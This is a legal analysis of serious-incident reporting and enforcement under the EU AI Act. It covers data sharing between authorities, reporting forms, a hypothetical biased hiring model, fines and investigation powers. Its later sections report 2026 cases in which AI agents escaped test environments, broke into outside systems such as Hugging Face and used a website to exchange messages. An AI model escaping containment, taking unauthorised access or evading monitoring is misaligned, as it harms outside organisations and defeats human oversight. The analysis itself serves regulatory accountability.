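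If ModelCo sells the tool itself, the equality body first has to decide whom to ask. The recitals of the 2026 amendment give the AI Office the responsibilities of a market surveillance authority for such tools, so the equality body should be able to ask the Office directly, although Article 77 does not name it.

### Confidentiality and limits on reuse

Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and continuing investigations. This duty is a reason not to publish reports, but it rarely prevents authorities from sharing them with each other, because the article expressly preserves their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. Equality bodies that receive documents must respect the same confidentiality. Stricter rules apply to police, border and asylum authorities, whose sensitive operational data are excluded from the exchange.

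Article 78 also allows authorities to request only strictly necessary data and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. This is a greater obstacle to finding patterns. If Belgium closed ToolCo's case in 2028 and deleted the test results, a Spanish authority with a similar case in 2030 could not compare them with its own. Keeping a short summary of each case, without applicants' data, would avoid much of this loss.

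Article 75a(8) further limits the AI Office, which may use the information it collects with its investigative powers over AI systems "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The Office can still use what it learns about ModelCo's hiring tool when it examines ModelCo's model, since the AI Act covers both. It is less clear whether the Office could give the same evidence to an equality body that wants to bring a case under discrimination law. Article 77 supports sharing, because it calls for exchanges that also serve other EU laws on fundamental rights. ModelCo would probably argue that Article 75a(8) prevails because it is more specific.

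The limit does not apply to evidence that the Belgian authority collects from ToolCo. The same discrimination could therefore be easier to prove if the tool came from an independent firm than if it came from ModelCo. The limit may not cover the incident report in either case, because ModelCo files it under Article 75 and the Office does not collect it under Article 75a.

The strictest condition applies to very large online platforms. According to the recitals, the Commission may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. If a job-search platform reports that its built-in hiring tool disadvantages women, the officials who supervise the platform could not rely on that report without the platform's consent, even though they and the AI Office are both part of the Commission. They may ask the AI Office for its opinion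 on some matters and regularly exchange views with it. Recitals cannot create binding rules by themselves, but Article 75a(8) supports this condition for evidence that the AI Office has collected.

### Databases, numbers and forms

The Act does not create a shared database of serious incidents. It does set up a public EU database where providers register most Annex III systems, and market surveillance authorities have an older database, ICSMS, for cases about ordinary products. They could record ToolCo's case in ICSMS because the general market surveillance rules treat AI systems as products. Those rules do not cover models, so ModelCo's report has no obvious place there.

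Little would connect two reports filed on the draft form for system incidents, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025). Each authority assigns its own reference number, but the form also asks for the system's registration number in the EU database, which is the same in every country. If ToolCo's tool failed in Belgium and Spain, officials could match the two reports by this registration number. If a Spanish firm built a different tool on the same model, that tool would have a different registration number, so officials couldn't match its reports to ToolCo's this way.

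The form has no field for the underlying general-purpose model. Its "Model" field is beside the serial number and the lot number and clearly means the product's model. Some providers may enter a language model there and others the name of their own product, which would make the field useless for searching. Another field is for the estimated number of "users affected". The users of ToolCo's tool are recruiters, so a literal answer would leave out the women who lost interviews.

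Providers can list other authorities to which they have already reported the incident. This would help if ToolCo had reported in several countries, but ToolCo cannot list a report by ModelCo that it does not know about.

The separate form for models follows the Code in identifying the model involved but omitting the registration number of the system in which the harm appeared. The form for systems includes that number but does not identify the model.

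This would be easy to correct, because the form for systems is still a draft and Article 62 requires the AI Office to provide standard templates for areas that the Board specifies. The Board could ask for a few identical fields in both forms, such as the model's name and version and the system's registration number. The Commission could also link its forms to the OECD's reporting framework, since its draft guidance aims to align with that framework wherever possible.

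### The case for separate files and the case for pooling

There are good reasons to keep the files separate. The Belgian authority can question the supermarket chain, read its job descriptions and order ToolCo to change the tool. The AI Office knows how to evaluate a language model but knows little about how Belgian supermarkets recruit. Separate files also make it clear who has to act. If five authorities and the AI Office all had the same report, each might wait for another to take the lead, and the seven days would pass without any of them acting.

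Secrecy is sometimes the strongest reason not to share a report. A report on a systemic-risk model may explain exactly how a criminal got past a safeguard to produce malicious software. Sending it to authorities and equality bodies in 27 countries would create many chances for a leak, and companies might respond by writing vaguer reports.

The argument for pooling reports is that one model can fail in many systems at once. If those failures are spread across five countries, each national authority may receive only one report. The authorities would then have each system repaired separately and leave the model unchanged.

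The reasons for keeping separate files mostly support separate investigations, which authorities can run while still sharing basic facts. Belgium can stay responsible for ToolCo's tool even if Spain knows that the tool exists and which model it uses. Secrecy matters much more for a method of attack than for a statement that a hiring tool disadvantaged women. The authorities could therefore share a short index of all incidents, with the full reports available on request. Each entry would need only the date, country, use, type of harm, affected group, system and model. Article 78 would allow this if the authorities kept the index confidential.

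An index would require small firms to find out which version of a model they were using on a given day, and officials would have to enter the cases consistently. It would also make people more likely to blame the model too quickly.

### Five hiring tools in five countries

Suppose ModelCo updates its model in January 2029. Five independent firms have each built a hiring tool on it, and each sells its tool in one country. In March, all five report an incident:

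| Country | What the report describes | Cause the provider suspects | Names ModelCo's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | fewer women interviewed | deduction for career breaks | yes |
| Spain | fewer women interviewed | low scores for part-time work | no |
| Poland | fewer mothers interviewed | wording of the job descriptions | no |
| Finland | lower scores for women | not yet known | yes |
| Italy | unexplained drop in some scores | a software fault | no |

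Under the current rules, each authority takes measures within seven days, for instance by having the provider pause the rankings. A central office handling all five cases would probably be slower. Equality bodies in four countries hear about the incidents. The Italian one may not, because the report does not mention sex and the authority may think the problem is purely technical.

The Commission receives five notices, each with a different provider and registration number. They give four suspected causes between them, and at most two name the model. A careful official might connect the Belgian and Finnish cases, especially if ModelCo had also filed a report. But ModelCo may have heard nothing from its customers, and no one is responsible for comparing the notices. If nobody makes the connection, the five firms adjust their own instructions, the model stays the same, and a sixth firm, in Portugal,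 discovers the same bias in the autumn.

If the authorities pooled everything, they would have the evidence, but an official in Warsaw would have to read reports from four other countries, in several languages and mostly about employers that Poland does not supervise. With an index, the official could search for hiring tools that had disadvantaged women since January and find four entries with the same model. A search by model would also find the Italian case, and the Italian authority might then check whether the lower scores belonged mainly to women. The AI Office could then request the full reports and test the old and new versions of the model on the same invented CVs.

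Five failures in hiring tools that use the same model do not prove that the model caused them. If 60% of all hiring tools in the EU ran on ModelCo's model, the chance that five unrelated failures would all involve it is about 8%. If only 20% did, the chance is about one in 3,000. To judge this, the authorities would need to know which model every registered hiring tool uses, including the tools that work well. The EU database could supply this if providers had to name the model when they registered, but the Act does not include it in the required registration details.

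The authorities are most likely to miss a fault in a model when independent firms have built different products on it. If one independent firm had sold a single tool in all five countries, the registration number would already connect the five reports. If ModelCo had sold the tool itself, all the reports would have gone to the AI Office, which could have compared them on the first day.

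## Incidents reported and not reported in 2026, and how the duties are enforced

Article 55 had its first real tests in 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and got into other organisations' computers. An agent is a system in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself, for instance by running commands and visiting websites. OpenAI reported one event to the AI Office but had not reported two others by mid-September. By early December the Commission had questioned both companies but had not opened formal proceedings.

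### Four events

| Event | Date (2026) | What happened | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | OpenAI's agents broke into the platform | yes |
| German-language website | public by early September | OpenAI's agents used it as a message board | no |
| RubyGems | May, public since 11 September | OpenAI's agents targeted a software registry | none by 18 September |
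| Three outside organisations | summer | an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access | not publicly known |

OpenAI's models escaped during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets (Bastians and Herbosch). They got in through a zero-day flaw, a weakness the software's makers did not yet know about, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July and also notified the AI Office. The notification date does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the Code of Practice's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

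*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Californian officials judged that the break-in fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The other two OpenAI events came to light in September. Euractiv reported that the company's agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum, and that OpenAI had not reported this. Independent security researchers then said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about exploiting flaws. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the events and was in contact with OpenAI, but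 had received no formal report.

Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but neither the company nor the Commission seems to have said whether these included a formal report under Article 55.

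### Whether OpenAI had to report them

Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to report even this one. They can disagree because Article 3(49) lists harms, and breaking into a computer is not one of them. A break-in is therefore reportable only if it leads to a listed harm.

An intrusion is unlikely to cause deaths or injuries. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible, and a company can usually restore its servers. Serious harm to property is more plausible, since the victim may lose data or have to rebuild its systems, but nobody has settled when such damage becomes serious.

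The remaining limb concerns fundamental rights. If agents copy users' personal data during a break-in, the copying probably has no legal basis under the GDPR. A data protection authority might well hold the developer responsible because it was running the agents, though the developer could reply that it never decided to collect the data.

Suppose ModelCo's agents escape and break into two companies' servers on the same night, damaging neither. One server holds customer records and the other holds weather measurements. The first break-in may be a serious incident and the second probably is not, which is odd because ModelCo's containment failed in the same way both times. This supports the second half of Bastians and Herbosch's claim, because a future escape could be as alarming as the one in July and still cause none of the listed harms.

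OpenAI promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches when it signed the Code, so the question matters less for it than for competitors that have not signed.

The German-language website is an easier case. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places an event involving a wiki, apparently the same site, below the Act's standard. That seems right, because posting messages on someone else's site may be a nuisance but does not normally cause any of the listed harms. A regulator would still want to hear about such an event, since agents that find a way to exchange messages may be harder to contain next time.

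Whether the RubyGems case had to be reported depends on disputed facts. If the agents only downloaded public files, there was nothing to report. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, there was probably no serious incident either. If they succeeded, the event could be a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. OpenAI said it could not confirm the claims, but it could still have had a duty to report, because signatories must also report when they have a reasonable suspicion. Whether OpenAI had grounds for suspicion depends on its logs from May, which outsiders cannot see.

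Euractiv wrote that the Hugging Face break-in seems to be the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, and inferred that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty rather narrowly. In early September the Commission had warned AI developers to take incident reporting seriously. The warning may have some effect on companies that expect to deal with the AI Office for years, but it does not specify which events they must report.

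In the meantime, companies decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of "misalignment", its term for models taking unexpected actions, and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. Such a framework can lead to the disclosure of events that the law does not cover, but the company can change it at any time.

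### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act applied to these incidents. They argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Both the Hugging Face break-in and the Anthropic incident happened during tests.

Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, sets out the argument most fully, using three definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, a developer has no Article 55 duties for a model it is still testing. Huxiu adds that the models that got out of control were in internal testing and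 their developers did not intend to release them.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may apply to models a company never releases. Recital 97, which addresses models that developers build into their own systems, supports this argument for a model that engineers already use at work, but less clearly for one that has only been run in an evaluation.

Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model reaches the market, so a developer could hardly rely on it if the agents ran on a model it was already selling. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but an agent's accidental escape onto the internet does not fit that term, which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data.

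The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory. If it also covers attacks on outsiders, the Act would require a report when a released chatbot helps to damage a company's property, but not when a more capable unreleased model does the damage itself. The legislators are unlikely to have wanted this, but a court might still apply the text as written, so the Commission cannot be confident of winning.

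OpenAI filed a report, but that does not settle whether it had to, because a company may report out of caution without accepting that it was obliged to.

The first proceedings may not clarify the reporting duty either. According to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by Stanciuc, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Assessing systemic risks is a separate duty under Article 55. A case about that duty could establish whether the Act applies to testing without clarifying which incidents a company has to report.

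### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office was "very cooperative" before the requests. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission has not published a list.

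Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests as covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave more detail. Constantin reports that the Office asked about security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. Monitoring matters most for incident reporting, because a developer that barely monitors its models will detect few incidents to report.

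Each request was titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The 2026 rules for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision make the same distinction. Article 91, which governs requests to model providers, does not, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with such a request. A provider that treated the request as optional because it was called "simple" could therefore be fined.

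dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the cyberattacks. The AI Office did so after finding that the documents the companies had provided voluntarily were insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the two cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

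According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The newsletter appeared on 24 November, and it is unclear whether these questions came from the October requests or from a later round.

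The Commission can avoid relying on the uncertain definition of "serious incident" by asking a company how many incidents it has had. To punish a company for not filing a report, the Commission has to prove that the event was a serious incident. If the company gives an incomplete answer to a clear question about all its incidents, the Commission only has to prove that the company left something out. However, a company asked about "serious incidents" could again apply its own narrow reading. Asking about every time a model gained unauthorised access to an outside computer leaves much less room for interpretation.

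Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was "currently assessing" their replies. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, a group of organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called on the Commission to go further if necessary, from evaluating the models to imposing fines and removing the models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations.

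### Investigating a model provider

Suppose the AI Office suspects that ModelCo has concealed a serious incident with its model. The Commission has three powers it can use before it considers a fine:

- Under Article 91, it can demand ModelCo's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks.
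- Under Article 93, it can request changes, including restrictions on the model or its withdrawal from the market.

The first point of Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation and representatives in the EU, but it does not mention Article 55. The Commission therefore has no express power to request that ModelCo file the missing report, but it can obtain the same facts under Article 91.

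*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since August 2026, sets out the enforcement procedure. To evaluate a model, the Commission can require access to its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.

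These are strong powers for finding out what a model can do, but they are less suited to finding out what happened on a particular night in May. Investigators need old logs, internal messages and conversations with staff for that, and Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission enter a model provider's offices. GovAI also criticises the EU for not requiring an independent outside investigation after an incident. The AI Office starts from the company's own account and has to ask the company for more information.

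For AI systems under its supervision, the European Union's 2026 amendment also allows the Office to enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If ModelCo also sold its own hiring tool, inspectors could visit its Dublin office to investigate the tool but not the model inside it. They could probably use any evidence about the model they came across there, because both investigations enforce the AI Act.

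To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends ModelCo its preliminary findings. ModelCo then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. ModelCo might challenge such an order, because the regulation cites as its particular legal basis two provisions of the Act on the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines, not on emergency bans.

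The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If ModelCo should have reported an incident in March 2027, the period would run until March 2032. A request for information in June 2030 would restart the period, giving the Commission until June 2035, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. For continuing conduct, the five years begin only when the conduct ends. The Commission could argue that a failure to report continues until the company files the report, so the period would not start until then.

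### The maximum fines

Article 101 limits fines for model providers to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If ModelCo has a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. The table shows the maximum for a company of that size on each route:

| | Model (Article 101) | System under a national authority (Article 99) | System under the AI Office (Article 75c) |
|---|---|---|---|
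| Failing to report a serious incident | €600 million | depends on national law | €600 million |
| Misleading answer to a request | €600 million | €200 million | €200 million |
| Penalty for each day of delay | none in the article | depends on national law | about €2.7 million |
| Time limit for imposing a fine | five years | depends on national law | five years |

The daily penalty is 5% of average daily turnover, which is about €55 million for this company. The AI Office can impose it, for example, to make a company submit to an inspection or comply with a decision against it. The Implementing Regulation also mentions periodic penalties for model providers, but Article 101 provides only for fines.

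The entry for national authorities is vague because the 3% limit in Article 99(4) applies only to the obligations listed there, and Article 73 is not among them. The list includes the general duties of providers in Article 16, the duties of deployers in Article 26 and, since July 2026, the duties to share information along the supply chain. Article 99(1) requires Member States to provide effective penalties for every infringement of the Act, so a provider that fails to report can still be penalised. But each of the 27 countries can set its own maximum, and these may be quite different.

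In the invented hiring case, if the Belgian supermarket chain identifies a serious incident and tells nobody, it breaches Article 26(5), which the list covers, and could be fined up to 3% of its turnover. Oddly, if ToolCo knows about the same incident and does not report it, the 3% limit does not clearly apply, although ToolCo built the tool and has the main duty to report.

An authority can often get around this gap. Article 16 requires providers to have a quality management system, which under Article 17 must include procedures for reporting serious incidents. If ToolCo has no such procedures, it has breached a listed obligation. Article 16 also refers to Article 20, which requires a provider to inform the authorities immediately when it learns that its system presents a risk. A tool that discriminates against women presents a risk to fundamental rights, so ToolCo would probably breach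 Article 20 as well by staying silent. The gap is more likely to matter when ToolCo has proper procedures and tells the authority about the risk, but misses the deadline for the incident report.

The legislators avoided the problem for systems under the AI Office. Article 75c expressly allows fines under Article 99(4) for breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed", so the maximum fine is clear if ModelCo sells the hiring tool itself and fails to report. The legislators could have added Article 73 to the list in Article 99(4), since they were already amending that paragraph. Perhaps they thought the references to Articles 17 and 20 were enough, or perhaps they overlooked the omission.

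ToolCo's fine would be small in any case. Fines for smaller companies are capped at the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000 for a listed breach. Article 101 makes no such exception for small model developers.

### Whether a fine is likely

A fine for an unreported incident from 2026 seems unlikely to come close to these maximums. Under Article 101, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If lawyers disagree about whether the Act covered an event, the provider can argue that it followed a reasonable reading. Each warning the Commission issues weakens this defence, and publishing a clear definition would weaken it much more.

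The dates are also an obstacle to fines. Article 101 has applied only since 2 August 2026, but the RubyGems events took place in May and the Hugging Face break-in in July. EU law does not allow heavier penalties than those in force at the time of the offence, so the Commission probably cannot fine a company for a failure that ended before 2 August. It has a better case if the failure continued after that date, for instance because a company still had not filed a report it owed.

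Fines could also discourage reporting. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident and may now face proceedings over it. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to keep quiet. The Act partly addresses this concern for systems, because Article 99(7) requires an authority setting a fine to consider whether the company itself disclosed the infringement. Article 101, which covers models, does not mention this factor, though it requires fines to be proportionate and takes account of commitments under the Code. The Commission could reassure developers by stating publicly that it will reduce fines for prompt reporting.

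### How unreported incidents come to light

GovAI found that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the firms that the agents had broken into. EU reporting is missing from this list, partly by design, because reports to the AI Office are not public. Outsiders can therefore judge the reporting duty only when an incident becomes known some other way and a journalist asks the Commission whether anyone filed a report. This is how it became known, four months after the events, that no one had reported the RubyGems incident.

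The AI Office can also learn of incidents that providers don't report. Mätzler notes that it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream providers such as ToolCo.

Whistleblowers are probably the most valuable of these sources for incidents inside a lab, because staff may be the only people who know about them. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it is much less certain to help an engineer in California whose employer fires her for contacting EU regulators.

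Complaints work better for harm that outsiders can see. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, and the AI Office can act on such complaints about the systems it supervises. For models, only downstream providers have a formal right to complain under the Act. If the Commission opens proceedings after a complaint from ToolCo and then wants to close them without a fine, it must hear ToolCo first. A victim such as Hugging Face can use the complaint tool but has no comparable right.

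The Act's panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert can trigger an evaluation of the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. But it needs some evidence of the risk before it can send an alert, so it is better placed to assess an incident than to discover one.

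All these channels are more likely to reveal cyberattacks than biased hiring, because cyberattacks leave traces that victims and outside researchers can follow, whereas rejected applicants rarely notice bias. A whistleblower at ModelCo could reveal a biased update only if somebody there had tested it for bias. All four known events from 2026 involve agents acting on outside computers, which probably reflects what people can detect as well as what goes wrong.

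### Why high-risk systems have no comparable record

No similar list of reported and unreported incidents exists for hiring tools, credit scoring or exam software, mainly because their providers most likely have no duty to report before December 2027. The lack of reports therefore does not show how often these tools cause harm.

Once the duty applies, a missing report from ToolCo should be easier to detect, because the Belgian authority can compare ToolCo's reports with the supermarket chain's alerts. If the chain's alert arrives in June and ToolCo has sent nothing by July, an official can ask why. The AI Office can't make a similar comparison for ModelCo's model, because only ModelCo has to tell it about incidents.

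The comparison helps only if a company in the chain sends the alert, which is doubtful in a discrimination case. If both companies stay silent, the authority has to rely on complaints, equality bodies or its own inspections. It will also monitor far more companies than the AI Office does, most of them too small to interest journalists or security researchers.

The public may see little of even a well-run reporting system, because Article 73 does not require authorities to publish the reports they receive. The AI Office must publish its decisions against providers of the systems it supervises, including the providers' names and any fines. That provision does not require national authorities to do the same, so whether the public hears about a fine for ToolCo could depend on Belgian or Dutch law.
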